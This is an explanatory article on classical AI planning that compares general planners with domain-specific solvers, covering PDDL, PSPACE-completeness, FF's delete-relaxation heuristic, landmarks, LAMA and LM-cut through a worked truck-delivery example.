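# Domain-independent planners versus domain-specific solvers: what a general planner gives up in efficiency

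## Planning problems and the ways to specialize a solver

Automated planning is a branch of artificial intelligence. A planner takes a description of a situation, the available actions and a goal, and returns a sequence of actions that leads from the situation to the goal. The field began in the late 1960s with Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Shakey's planner, STRIPS (1971), worked out how the robot could move between locations, push objects and unblock doors. Aiello and Georgievski's *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) counts STRIPS among the first planning algorithms.

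A domain-independent planner is one fixed program that accepts any problem in a standard notation, about trucks or elevators or stacks of blocks, with no hints on how to solve it. Other programs solve a single family of problems, such as Rubik's Cube, and are useless for anything else. A general planner saves people the work of writing a new program for each kind of problem. Researchers can measure how much extra time and memory it uses and how much worse its plans are, and the results differ a great deal from one kind of problem to another.

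### The planning task

Most of the measurements come from classical planning, the simplest setting. The world has finitely many states, the planner starts with a complete description of the initial state, each action has exactly one outcome, and nothing changes except through the planner's own actions. A classical planning task consists of a set F of facts, a set O of actions, an initial state I and a goal G. A state is the set of facts that are true at some moment, so I is a subset of F. The goal is also a subset of F, containing only the facts that must hold at the end.

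Each action *a* consists of three sets of facts: its preconditions pre(*a*), its add list add(*a*) and its delete list del(*a*). It is applicable in a state S if pre(*a*) ⊆ S. Hoffmann and Nebel, in *The FF Planning System* (2001), define the resulting state as (S ∪ add(*a*)) \ del(*a*), which adds the facts the action makes true and then removes those it makes false. A plan is a sequence of actions, each applicable when its turn comes, that leads to a state where every fact in G is true.

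We will use a small example from here on. Three places, A, B and C, lie in a line. A truck is at A and a package is at B. The goal is to have the package at C and the truck at A. Every action costs 1.

| Action | Preconditions | Add list | Delete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| drive from x to a neighbouring place y | truck at x | truck at y | truck at x |
| load at x | truck at x, package at x | package in truck | package at x |
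| unload at x | truck at x, package in truck | package at x | package in truck |

The shortest plan has six steps: drive to B, load, drive to C, unload, drive to B, drive to A. Half of the goal, the truck at A, is already true at the start, but the first step makes it false and the last two restore it. Because steps can interfere with goals in this way, planning involves more than achieving each goal in turn.

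The task has seven facts, which give 128 possible sets of facts, but only 12 of these sets can occur because the truck is always in one of three positions and the package in one of four. With *k* packages there are 3 × 4^*k* states, or more than three trillion for twenty packages. Planners therefore work from a compact description and generate states only as they need them.

Such descriptions are usually written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which a committee devised for the first International Planning Competition in 1998. PDDL separates a domain from a task. The domain declares the types of object, the facts that can be true of them, and the actions, with variables in place of particular trucks and places. The task adds the objects, the initial state and the goal. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in the manual *PDDL*, describe the language as a way to express the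 "physics" of a domain, meaning what actions are possible and what they do. They left out "advice", annotations about which actions to use for which goals, even though they expected most planners to need some. Torralba and Croitoru, in their lecture slides *Planning Systems and the IPC*, give "Physics, not advice" as the credo of automatic planning.

A program can therefore be general in three ways. It may accept any domain. It may accept any task within one domain, as a delivery program does if it handles every map and any number of packages. Or it may accept any goal while the map, the objects and the starting positions stay fixed. A domain-independent planner is general in all three ways, and a measurement of the efficiency it loses by accepting any domain may not apply to the efficiency it loses by accepting any goal.

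People who argue about the goals of advanced AI cite planners because a planner takes its goal as a separate input, so changing one line of the task file makes the same program work towards a different goal. This bears on the strong orthogonality thesis, which claims that an intelligent agent faces no difficulty in pursuing a goal beyond the computational tractability of that goal.

### Heuristic search

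Most current planners search forward from the initial state. They generate the states that one action can reach, pick one, generate its successors, and continue until they find a state that contains the goal. To pick well, they use a heuristic, a function h that estimates the remaining cost from a state to the goal.

Greedy best-first search always expands the state with the smallest h. It keeps an open list of states it has generated but not yet expanded, and a closed list of those it has expanded. *GONDOR to the Rescue* (2026) describes it as the de facto state of the art for finding some plan fast, but notes that the search stores every state it generates and that large plateaus of states with similar estimates can swell the open list. A* search instead expands the state with the smallest f = g + h, where g is the cost of the path so far. The survey *AI Planning* (2024) notes that A* is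 guaranteed to return a plan of least cost if h is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates.

A crude heuristic shows how greedy search and A* behave on the truck problem. Let h be the number of goal facts that are still false. At the start h is 1, and the only possible move, driving to B, raises it to 2. After the truck has loaded the package, greedy search goes straight back to A, because having the truck there lowers h to 1. It also tries unloading the package at A before it explores the state with the loaded truck at C. Depending on how it breaks ties, greedy search expands between eight and eleven of the twelve states, while A* expands nine. Both return the six-step plan, but only A* proves that no shorter one exists. These detours don't matter in a problem with twelve states, but in one with three trillion, a heuristic that needlessly sends the search back to A makes the search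 impractical. The quality of h accounts for much of the difference between planners.

Optimal planning means finding a plan of provably least cost, while satisficing planning means finding any acceptable plan. Usage varies a little, and *Bilevel MCTS for Amortized O(1) Node Selection in Classical Planning* (2025) calls a setting that ignores plan quality "agile" and keeps "satisficing" for solvers that still try to shorten their plans. The usual score for both optimal and satisficing planners is coverage, the number of tasks solved within fixed time and memory limits. For example, *Parallel Greedy Best-First Search with a Bound on Expansions Relative to Sequential Search* (2024) reports coverage out of 1,260 benchmark problems.

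### What the worst case rules out

In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, with no limit on time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because every problem in PSPACE can be translated into any one of them in polynomial time.

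One half of the proof shows that planning needs only a polynomial amount of memory. With *n* facts there are at most 2^*n* states. A plan with 2^*n* steps or more must pass through some state twice, and cutting out the loop leaves a shorter plan, so a solvable task always has a plan of fewer than 2^*n* steps. A program can check for such a plan without storing it by trying every state as a midpoint and checking each half the same way. The halving goes only about *n* levels deep, so the program holds about *n* states in memory at a time, though the running time is enormous. For the other half of the proof, Bylander encoded an arbitrary Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) with a polynomial amount of tape as a planning task. Facts describe the tape, actions carry out the machine's steps, and a plan exists exactly when the machine accepts its input.

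Classical planning is PSPACE-complete, so no program can decide every classical planning task in polynomial time unless every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time algorithm. Hardly anyone believes that, though nobody has disproved it. Bylander called his results "not encouraging for domain-independent planning". He had tried restricting the actions, but the problem stays PSPACE-complete even if every action has at most two preconditions, both positive, and at most two effects.

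The truck domain fits within those limits, but its deliveries are easy to plan. Worst-case hardness applies to the whole set of tasks that the notation can express, and does not determine how hard any particular domain is. Hoffmann and Nebel judged that in almost all of the benchmark domains of their day, a program could in principle find a non-optimal plan in polynomial time. A standard example is Blocks World, in which the goal is to rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. A program can put every block on the table, then build the required stacks from the bottom up. Finding the *shortest* plan is NP-hard, according to earlier results that Bylander cites, and it is just as hard for a program written specially for Blocks World as for a general one.

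The theorem also doesn't compare general programs with special ones. A planner could check whether its input is Blocks World, run the unstacking procedure if so, and search otherwise. It would accept every task and the theorem would fully apply to it, but on Blocks World it would be about as fast as a dedicated program. Bylander speculated that the study of general planning would become the study of many special-purpose problems and of techniques for encoding them in a general planner, much as one programming language can express any number of algorithms. It is an empirical question whether a planner can find such procedures without a person supplying them.

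### From general planners to dedicated solvers

A hand-tailored planner falls between a domain-independent planner and a dedicated solver. It is a general search engine to which people add advice for each domain. *Current Trends in Automated Planning* (Nau, 2007) illustrates the need for advice with a trip from the University of Maryland to a laboratory in Toulouse. A planner given only the physics of travel might first consider walking to Baltimore, cycling to Philadelphia and taking a taxi to Pittsburgh. A person would tell it to fly long distances and take taxis for short ones.

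Nau compares the three kinds of planner on human effort and performance. Domain-independent planners take the least work to set up for a new domain and typically perform worst in it, while dedicated programs take the most work and can perform best. Hand-tailored planners, which he calls "domain-configurable", fall between the two on effort and perform close to the level of dedicated programs. Nau had a stake in this comparison because he helped build SHOP2, one of the leading hand-tailored planners. But he also reports evidence against general planning as a whole, since most of the planners that had reached practical use by then, including those for the Mars rovers and for bending sheet metal, were domain-specific.

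A dedicated solver for the truck problem is a few lines long. For each package, it drives to the package, loads it, drives to its destination and unloads it. It then drives the truck to wherever the goal requires. The program does no search because a person worked out the method beforehand, and it fails if the task includes, for example, a bridge that collapses after one crossing.

*Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (Geffner, 2018) divides programs into learners, which derive a function from data or experience, and solvers, which take a model of a problem and compute the answer without any training. On Atari video games, a planner called IW(1) and a neural network called DQN played about equally well. DQN needed a great deal of data and training time but then reacted instantly, while IW(1) needed no training but took about half a second per move. A planner is a solver that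 must accept any problem that fits its model, although all the models Geffner discusses are intractable in the worst case. He argues that a domain-independent solver therefore has to exploit the structure of each problem, so that its performance in a given domain approaches that of a solver built for the domain. The remaining gap measures how much efficiency the general planner gives up.

Geffner also wrote that learners can handle new problems only after experience with related ones, and cannot produce a heuristic valid for all problems. The boundary between learners and solvers has since become less clear. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses language models to write heuristics as Python code for a conventional greedy search.

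### Four prices of generality

A general planner can fall short of a special one in four ways, and published comparisons often run them together.

A constant slowdown means that the general planner takes, say, 100 times as long as the domain-specific solver on every task. How much this reduces the size of the tasks it can solve depends on the domain. If the running time of both programs doubles with each extra package, the general planner can handle six or seven fewer packages within a given time limit. If the running time grows with the cube of the number of packages, it can handle only about a fifth as many.

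When a general planner scales worse than a specialized program, the ratio between their running times grows with the size of the problem. If the specialized program needs *n*² steps and the general one needs 2^*n*, they take 100 and 1,024 steps at *n* = 10, but 2,500 and about a quadrillion at *n* = 50. Faster hardware does not solve this. The difference in scaling can also be milder. Many planners begin by listing every action with its particular objects filled in, and Aiello and Georgievski calculate that 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations give 45 million versions of the load action alone. A dedicated logistics program does not need to write out that list.

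Plans can also be worse, which running times do not measure. Suppose two packages at B must go to C. Carrying them together takes eight steps, while carrying them one after the other takes ten. A fast planner may well return the ten-step plan, and so may a hastily written dedicated program, including the one sketched above if it finishes each delivery before starting the next.

Finally, a general planner may run out of time or memory on a task that a domain-specific solver finishes easily. Coverage, the number of tasks solved within fixed limits, records such failures but doesn't show how close the planner came to finishing. A planner that needed one more minute and a planner that needed a thousand years both get zero for the task. Comparisons of plan length have a related problem, because they have to leave out every task that only one of the programs solved, and those tend to be the hard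 ones.

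## How the FF planner estimates distance by ignoring what actions undo

A person writing a delivery program knows that a package can't move until a truck reaches it. A domain-independent planner has to derive its heuristic from only the precondition, add and delete lists in the task description. In the 1990s several planners began to do this by solving a simplified version of the task at every state they examined. One of the most successful was FF, short for Fast-Forward, which Hoffmann and Nebel entered in the 2000 planning competition.

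### The delete relaxation

FF simplifies a task by emptying every delete list. An action (pre(*a*), add(*a*), del(*a*)) becomes (pre(*a*), add(*a*), ∅), while the initial state and the goal stay the same. In the relaxed truck problem, driving from A to B makes "truck at B" true but leaves "truck at A" true, so the truck is in both places. Loading the package at B puts it in the truck and also leaves it at B.

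A program can empty each action's delete list in any task without knowing what the facts stand for. *SAP Speaks PDDL* (2014) describes a planner for business processes at the software company SAP that uses FF's heuristic off the shelf, after converting actions with uncertain outcomes into deterministic ones.

Relaxed tasks are easy to solve because a fact that becomes true stays true, so no action can do harm or needs to be applied twice. A program can apply every action whose preconditions hold, add the resulting facts, and repeat until nothing new appears. If all the goal facts are then true, a relaxed plan exists; otherwise, neither the relaxed task nor the original has a plan. This takes polynomial time, whereas the original problem is PSPACE-complete.

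Every real plan also works in the relaxed task. After each step, every fact that is true in the real task is also true in the relaxed one, possibly along with others. These extra facts can't block an action or a goal, because preconditions and goals only require facts to be true. So the shortest relaxed plan is never longer than the shortest real plan.

### Four estimates

The heuristic h+ is the length of the shortest relaxed plan from a state S to the goal. It never overestimates, so A* could use it to find optimal plans, but computing it is NP-hard. Bonet and Geffner (2001), in *Planning as heuristic search*, note that this follows from set covering. If no action has preconditions and each one adds a few of the goal facts, the shortest relaxed plan is the smallest set of actions whose add lists together cover the goal. Finding that set is the set covering problem, which is NP-hard.

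Planners therefore approximate h+. Bonet and Geffner, who built a planner called HSP, define two approximations, h-max and h-add. Both begin with the cost of reaching a single fact *p* from S:

- cost(*p*) = 0 if *p* ∈ S
- cost(*p*) = 1 + the minimum of cost(pre(*a*)) over all actions *a* that add *p*, otherwise

The two heuristics differ in the cost they give to a set of facts C, such as the preconditions of an action or the goal:

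- h-max: cost(C) = the maximum of cost(*p*) over all *p* in C
- h-add: cost(C) = the sum of cost(*p*) over all *p* in C

Both versions set h(S) = cost(G). The max version is admissible, since achieving a set of facts is at least as hard as achieving its hardest member, but it ignores every goal except the hardest. The additive version includes all the goals but treats them as independent, so it can count the same step several times and overestimate.

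At the start of the truck problem, "truck at A" and "package at B" cost 0, "truck at B" costs 1 and "truck at C" costs 2. Loading at B requires the truck to be there, so "package in truck" costs 2. Unloading at C requires both "truck at C" and "package in truck", which cost 2 each. "Package at C" therefore costs 1 + 2 = 3 under h-max and 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 under h-add. The other goal fact, "truck at A", is already true, so h-max is 3 and h-add is 5 for the whole goal. The shortest relaxed plan is to drive to B, load, drive to C and unload, so h+ is 4. h-add is one higher because it counts the drive to B twice, once for getting the truck to C and once for loading the package.

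The true cost is 6. The two missing steps are the truck's return from C to B and from B to A. In the relaxed task the truck never stops being at A, so a relaxed plan doesn't need to include them. All of these estimates leave out the return trip, and the additive heuristic comes closest to 6 only because its double counting happens to offset part of the omission.

### How FF finds a relaxed plan

FF constructs a relaxed plan and counts its actions. To do this, it uses a planning graph, a structure from Graphplan, the planner that Blum and Furst published in 1995. The graph alternates between layers of facts and layers of actions. Fact layer 0 holds the current state, action layer 0 holds every action applicable in it, fact layer 1 adds the facts those actions produce, and so on until a fact layer contains the whole goal. For the truck problem, this takes three rounds.

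| Layer | Facts that first appear | Actions that first become applicable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | truck at A, package at B | drive A to B |
| 1 | truck at B | drive B to A, drive B to C, load at B |
| 2 | truck at C, package in truck | drive C to B, unload at A, unload at B, unload at C |
| 3 | package at A, package at C | (FF stops here) |

FF then assigns each goal fact to the graph layer where it first appears. Working backward from the last layer, it takes each assigned fact and picks an action from the previous layer that adds it. That action's preconditions become new goals in the layers where they first appear, except for those already true in layer 0. If several actions could add a fact, FF picks the one with the lowest "difficulty", the sum of the layer numbers at which its preconditions first appear.

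In the truck problem, "package at C" is a goal in layer 3, and FF picks "unload at C" for it. This creates two goals in layer 2, "truck at C" and "package in truck", for which FF picks "drive B to C" and "load at B". Both need "truck at B", which becomes a goal in layer 1, and "drive A to B" supplies it. The goal "truck at A" belongs to layer 0 and needs no action. If O₀, O₁, …, Oₘ₋₁ are the sets of actions picked in each layer, the FF heuristic is

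h(S) = |O₀| + |O₁| + … + |Oₘ₋₁|

which here gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The drive to B counts once even though two other actions depend on it.

Without delete lists, no action interferes with another, so the backward pass never has to undo a choice. Hoffmann and Nebel prove that the whole computation takes polynomial time. The resulting plan is not always the shortest relaxed plan, so the FF heuristic can exceed h+ and is not admissible. Later planners compute the heuristic slightly differently. *Scale-Adaptive Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation in Classical Planning* (2023) defines it by choosing the cheapest action for each fact according to another heuristic, such as h-add, so two planners described as using the FF heuristic can produce different values.

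### Helpful actions and enforced hill-climbing

A relaxed plan also suggests what to do next. Let G₁(S) be the set of facts that FF assigned to layer 1 while extracting the plan. The helpful actions in S are those that are applicable now and add at least one of these facts:

H(S) = { *a* : pre(*a*) ⊆ S and add(*a*) ∩ G₁(S) ≠ ∅ }

Suppose the truck is at B with the package aboard. It can drive to A, drive to C, or unload the package. The relaxed plan needs "truck at A" and "truck at C" in layer 1, so both drives are helpful actions. Unloading at B is not helpful, so FF does not consider it.

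FF combines this pruning with a search method that Hoffmann and Nebel call enforced hill-climbing. From its current state, FF runs a breadth-first search, checking states one step away, then two, and so on, until it finds a state with a strictly lower h. It adds the path to that state to its plan and searches again from there, never reconsidering a step it has added. Ordinary hill-climbing moves to the best neighbouring state and can wander when no neighbour is better than the current state. Hoffmann and Nebel chose enforced hill-climbing because in their test problems a better state was usually only a few steps away.

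The FF heuristic and h+ give the same estimate in every state along the best plan for the truck problem.

| Last step taken | h-max | h+ and FF | h-add | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| drive to B | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| load | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| drive to C | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| unload | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| drive to B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| drive to A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Driving to B leaves the FF heuristic, h, at 4. The relaxed plan no longer needs the outward drive, but it now needs an action to make "truck at A" true again. FF searches one step further, finds that loading lowers h to 3, and adds both steps to the plan. It adds driving to C and unloading in the same way. The last two drives each lower h by 1. FF finds the six-step plan after evaluating eight or nine of the twelve states, depending on the order in which it tries actions.

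Two further techniques keep FF from achieving goals too early. The first discards a state if FF has just achieved a goal there and the relaxed plan from that state contains an action that would delete the goal in the real problem. In the truck problem, this rules out driving back to A with the package still aboard, the detour that greedy search took when its heuristic was the number of false goals. The second technique, the goal agenda, looks for pairs of goals that have to be achieved in a certain order. FF then plans for the first group of goals and adds the later groups one at a time until it has included them all.

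Because enforced hill-climbing never backtracks, it can enter a dead end, a state from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal. If a task has no dead ends, enforced hill-climbing without the pruning techniques always finds a plan, because a path to the goal always exists and the breadth-first search will eventually reach a state with h = 0. But deciding whether a task has dead ends is PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning itself, so FF doesn't check. If hill-climbing fails, which usually happens quickly, FF discards its partial plan and restarts with greedy best-first search. This search uses the same heuristic without any pruning and will find a plan if one exists, given enough time and memory.

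### Recomputing the estimate at every state

FF builds a new planning graph and extracts a new relaxed plan for every state it evaluates. Unpop, the planner McDermott described in *A Heuristic Estimator for Means-Ends Analysis in Planning* (1996), had already recomputed its estimates on this scale. After each step, it worked backward from the goal through the missing facts, the actions that could supply them and those actions' missing preconditions, until it reached actions it could take immediately. Its cost formula resembles h-add. The cost of a goal is the sum of the costs of its missing parts, and each part costs one more than the preconditions of the cheapest action that supplies it.

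McDermott's main test was a robot on a grid of streets, with locked intersections and keys to open them. In one problem, whose shortest plan had 43 steps, the first graph took about 25 seconds to build on a workstation of the time and gave an estimate of 36. He conceded that rebuilding the graph after every step might seem to make no sense, but argued that the graph is made of facts, and *n* facts can combine into 2^*n* states. He calculated that the problem had 16 million states even with only two of the keys in play.

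Bryce and Kambhampati write in *A Tutorial on Planning Graph–Based Reachability Heuristics* that a planner called IxTeT used a similar estimate in 1994, and that Bonet and Geffner later arrived at the idea independently. In the 1998 competition, HSP solved 82 of the 140 first-round problems, while its three rivals solved 63 or 64 each, but HSP often took longer or found longer plans.

Computing h-add took more than 80% of HSP's running time. On the 15-Puzzle, in which numbered tiles slide around a four-by-four frame, HSP generated fewer than a thousand states per second. Bonet and Geffner compare this with a dedicated solver for the larger 24-Puzzle, which generated several hundred thousand per second. The puzzles differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that HSP was at least a few hundred times slower per state. A programmer who knows the puzzle can supply a simple formula, such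 as the total number of rows and columns by which the tiles are out of place, whereas HSP has to compute its estimate from the action lists every time. The slowdown is close to constant, although the time per state also grows with the number of facts and actions in the task.

To avoid the repeated work, Bonet and Geffner built HSPr, a version that searches backward from the goal. HSPr estimates the distance from the initial state to every fact once, then only adds up the stored numbers. It generated states six or seven times as fast as HSP2, their best forward planner, and solved package-delivery problems in about a quarter of the time. On the Tower of Hanoi, however, it solved problems with at most five disks, while HSP2 solved all the problems up to eight. Backward search spent time on combinations of facts that could never occur, and HSPr couldn't correct a bad estimate because it never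 recomputed the stored distances. Some of the computation at each state therefore improves the search's guidance, and in some domains skipping it makes the planner slower overall.

### Why FF was faster than HSP

FF outperformed the other fully automatic planners in the 2000 competition, which allowed each planner half an hour per task. In the Schedule domain, where a planner assigns objects to machines, FF evaluated 637 states to solve one of the largest tasks. Those states had 523,030 successors, and pruning left only the 7,663 that came from helpful actions. FF was also the only planner to solve full-sized games of Freecell, completing four out of five. In Blocks World it solved only about two thirds of the larger tasks, but it solved them quickly. One took FF 1.27 seconds and took System-R, the only planner that solved the whole set, 892 seconds. FF's plans for elevator problems were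 on average 11% longer than optimal and at worst 33% longer.

HSP and FF both rely on the delete relaxation, so Hoffmann and Nebel wrote a program to find out where the difference between them came from. It had three switches: FF's heuristic or h-add, enforced or ordinary hill-climbing, and helpful actions or all actions. With every switch off, it imitated the HSP of 1998. They ran all eight combinations on 939 tasks from 20 domains, with limits of 150 seconds and 128 megabytes, and left out FF's goal-ordering techniques and its second search. The table gives the average running times in seconds for seven of the domains, with unsolved tasks counted as 150.

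| Domain | HSP imitation | FF's heuristic only | Helpful actions and enforced hill-climbing, with h-add | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 138.06 | 119.53 | 18.73 | 11.73 |
| Schedule | 135.50 | 131.12 | 12.23 | 13.77 |
| Logistics | 79.27 | 102.09 | 10.18 | 11.94 |
| Gripper | 2.75 | 1.21 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Blocks World (four operators) | 0.60 | 8.81 | 25.19 | 40.65 |
| Bulldozer | 4.47 | 3.24 | 128.40 | 141.04 |
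| Briefcaseworld | 16.35 | 5.84 | 150.00 | 150.00 |

Most of the speed came from the search method and the pruning. FF's heuristic produced significantly faster runs in eight to ten domains, depending on the search and pruning settings, but often only by a small factor. In Logistics, the program was slightly slower with it than with h-add. Enforced hill-climbing brought significant gains in 16 of the 20 domains when combined with helpful-actions pruning. Without the pruning, it hurt almost as often as it helped, because a breadth-first search over all possible actions grows too fast.

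Gripper, in which a robot with two grippers carries balls from room A to room B, is one of the domains where FF's better heuristic clearly mattered. Suppose the robot is in room A holding one ball, with *n* balls left on the floor. HSP's estimate is 4*n* − 2 if the robot picks up a second ball and 3*n* + 1 if it leaves for room B. With four or more balls left, leaving gets the lower estimate, so HSP favors making the trip with one gripper empty. Hoffmann and Nebel attribute this to HSP adding up separate step counts, which makes the move to room B look more useful than it is. FF counts only once any step that several balls share, and it picks up the second ball, which also shortens plans.

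Helpful-actions pruning failed badly in Bulldozer and Briefcaseworld. In Briefcaseworld, everything inside the briefcase moves with it, and under the relaxation a moved object also remains at its old location. A relaxed plan therefore never needs to take anything out, so the pruning removes the take-out actions that a real plan requires. The complete FF planner still solved Briefcaseworld tasks with 11 objects in under a second, presumably because its second search considers every action.

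Hoffmann and Nebel reported that in their testing domains, helpful actions never made hill-climbing fail on a task it would otherwise have solved. They had developed FF on problems from eight domains, which did not include Bulldozer or Briefcaseworld. All eight were in the 20-domain experiment, so its results probably overstate FF's general performance somewhat. Hoffmann and Nebel acknowledged that their approach favoured the examples they had used during development. FF receives no domain-specific advice, but its designers chose its methods by watching how it behaved in particular domains.

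## Landmarks, later methods and the competition record

At the start of the truck problem, the FF heuristic leaves out the return trip because it ignores what actions undo. Later planners kept the heuristic and combined it with other sources of guidance, such as landmarks. A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan for a task. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2010) gives the example of a box that has to travel by plane to another city. A person would see at once that the box must first get to the airport, which splits the problem into two smaller ones.

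### Landmarks and their orderings

A fact L is a landmark if every plan passes through at least one state that contains L. The first and last states count too, so all the initial facts and all the goals are landmarks. The truck problem has seven facts, and six of them are landmarks: "truck at A", "truck at B", "truck at C", "package at B", "package in truck" and "package at C". The exception is "package at A", since no plan needs to take the package there.

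Landmarks are more useful when a planner also has an order in which to achieve them. Planners use several kinds of ordering between a landmark L and a later landmark M.

| Ordering of L before M | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| natural | In every plan, L is true at some time before M is true | "truck at B" before "package at C" |
| necessary | Whenever an action makes M true, L was true one step earlier | "truck at B" before "truck at C" |
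| greedy-necessary | The same, but only for the first time M becomes true | "truck at A" before "truck at B" |
| reasonable | A plan that achieves M before L has to undo M and achieve it again | "package in truck" before "truck at C" |

"Truck at A" before "truck at B" is only greedy-necessary, because the truck also arrives at B from C on its way home. The ordering in the last row is reasonable because a truck that goes to C empty has to leave and come back.

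Every plan obeys the natural, necessary and greedy-necessary orderings, but it may break a reasonable ordering. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2004), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, point out that in the Tower of Hanoi a planner must achieve some goals, undo them and achieve them again. A planner that had to obey all the reasonable orderings there would never find a plan.

### Finding landmarks

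Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia proved that deciding whether a given fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether an ordering holds. To see why landmarks are hard to recognise, suppose we add two actions to any planning task. The first is always applicable and adds a new fact L. The second requires L and adds all the goal facts. If the original task has a plan, that plan still works without L, so L is not a landmark. Otherwise, every plan has to use the new actions, so L is a landmark. A program that recognised every landmark could therefore decide whether any planning task has a plan.

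Planners use only the landmarks they can find in polynomial time. The 2004 method works backward from the goals. For each candidate landmark, it finds the earliest actions in FF's planning graph that achieve it, and any precondition that all of these actions share becomes a new candidate. In the truck problem, only unloading at C achieves "package at C", so "truck at C" and "package in truck" become candidates. Repeating the step adds "truck at B" and "package at B", and then "truck at A", which completes the list of six.

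Looking only at the earliest actions can produce false candidates. Suppose one road runs from A to D through B and C, and a shorter one runs through E. The planning graph reaches D through E first, so "at E" becomes a candidate although the longer road avoids it. To catch such errors, the program tests each candidate L by deleting every action that adds L and checking whether the relaxed task can still be solved. If it can't, the real task can't be solved without L either, so L is a landmark. Otherwise the program discards L.

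Every fact that passes this test is a landmark, but the test misses some landmarks. For example, a driver who has one ticket and can buy only one more might need to pass two toll gates that each take one ticket. Every real plan includes buying the second ticket. In the relaxed task, however, the driver still has the first ticket after handing it over, so the goal can be reached without the second. The program has no comparable test for orderings, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that it recorded false orderings in a few domains.

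They used the landmarks to break a task into pieces, giving a planner a few at a time as temporary goals. Across eight domains, this made two versions of FF consistently faster, sometimes dramatically, and it sped up a local-search planner called LPG in about half the domains. The plans usually became slightly longer. When Richter, Westphal and a colleague tried the method with a newer planner, Fast Downward, average performance on the competition tasks of 1998 to 2006 got worse. Switching between temporary goals that interfered with one another lengthened the plans and sometimes led to dead ends.

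### How LAMA counts landmarks

LAMA, which Richter and Westphal built on Fast Downward, always searches for the original goal and uses landmarks only as guidance. It finds them with a similar backward method, but considers every action that could be the first to achieve a candidate, so it needs no separate test. It also uses disjunctive landmarks. If either of two planes could carry a box, "box in plane 1 or box in plane 2" is a landmark, although neither fact is a landmark on its own.

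As it searches, LAMA accepts a landmark once the landmark is true and LAMA has already accepted everything ordered before it. An accepted landmark becomes "required again" if it is now false and is either a goal or the greedy-necessary predecessor of a landmark that LAMA has not yet accepted. The landmark count of a state S is

h(S) = (landmarks not yet accepted) + (accepted landmarks required again)

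Along the best plan for the truck problem, the count develops as follows.

| Last step taken | Landmarks still to achieve | Landmark count | FF | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | truck at B, package in truck, truck at C, package at C | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| drive to B | package in truck, truck at C, package at C, truck at A (again) | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| load | truck at C, package at C, truck at A (again) | 3 | 3 | 4 |
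| drive to C | package at C, truck at A (again) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| unload | truck at A (again) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| drive to B | truck at A (again) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| drive to A | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On this path, the landmark count is further from the true cost than the FF heuristic in two states and never closer. It does better after a wrong move, such as driving the truck from B to C without loading the package. The FF heuristic then stays at 4, while the landmark count rises from 4 to 5, because LAMA does not accept "truck at C" before "package in truck", and the truck now has to go back to B.

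### Combining two heuristics in one search

LAMA keeps a separate open list for each of its two heuristics instead of adding their estimates together, and it takes states from the lists in turn. It can therefore expand a state that has a poor FF estimate but a good landmark count.

Each heuristic also marks some actions as preferred, much as FF marks helpful actions. FF discards all other actions until its first search fails, which caused its problems in Bulldozer and Briefcaseworld. LAMA instead puts the states reached by preferred actions into two additional lists. Whenever it finds a state with a better estimate than any before, it takes the next 1,000 states from these lists before it goes back to alternating. Richter and Westphal got similar results with values from 100 to 50,000.

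LAMA also saves time by computing a state's estimates only when it expands the state. Until then, it ranks the state by its parent's value. Once greedy search has found a plan, LAMA looks for lower-cost plans with weighted A*, which expands the state with the smallest g + w·h. Each time it finds one, it lowers the weight *w* and restarts from the initial state, because changing a plan's later steps may not make up for poor early ones.

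### What LAMA's parts contributed

The 2008 competition gave planners 30 minutes for each of 270 tasks from nine domains. Actions had different costs, and for each task it solved, a planner scored the cost of the best known plan divided by the cost of its own plan. When Richter and Westphal recalculated the scores with the best plans then known, LAMA had 227 points. The runner-up, with 169, was a version of FF that ignored action costs and that the organisers had included only as a baseline. LAMA would still have won with 218 points if its search had run ten times slower, and with 183 if it had run a hundred times slower.

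Richter and Westphal then ran LAMA with and without landmarks, and with heuristics that treated action costs in different ways.

| How the heuristics treat costs | Landmarks | Tasks solved (of 270) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count steps only | no | 254 | 220 |
| Count steps only | yes | 254 | 229 |
| Count costs only | no | 224 | 194 |
| Count costs only | yes | 249 | 217 |
| Add steps and costs | no | 223 | 201 |
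| Add steps and costs (LAMA) | yes | 252 | 227 |

Landmarks helped a great deal when the heuristics took costs into account, because cost estimates alone guided the search poorly. In Elevators, where slow lifts usually have lower costs than fast ones, the search solved all 30 tasks when it counted steps and only 15 when it counted costs. Landmarks did not increase the number of solved tasks when the heuristics counted only steps. The landmark count alone solved only 185 to 189 of the 270 tasks.

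Most of LAMA's lead over the baseline came from better plans. The baseline solved 227 tasks, 25 fewer than LAMA in this experiment, but it solved only 4 of the 30 tasks in Cyber Security, where it had trouble reading the very large task files. In the other eight domains, the baseline solved 223 tasks and LAMA solved 222. Both were close to the maximum of 240, so these tasks were too easy to show whether LAMA could solve harder problems than FF.

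### Landmarks for optimal planning

A single action may achieve several landmarks, so the landmark count can overestimate, and A* needs an estimate that never overestimates. LM-cut, a heuristic that Helmert and Domshlak introduced in 2009, uses sets of actions in place of facts. In each round, it finds a set from which every relaxed plan must use at least one action. It adds the cost of the cheapest action in the set to its estimate, subtracts that amount from the cost of every action in the set, and repeats until the h-max value of the remaining problem is 0.

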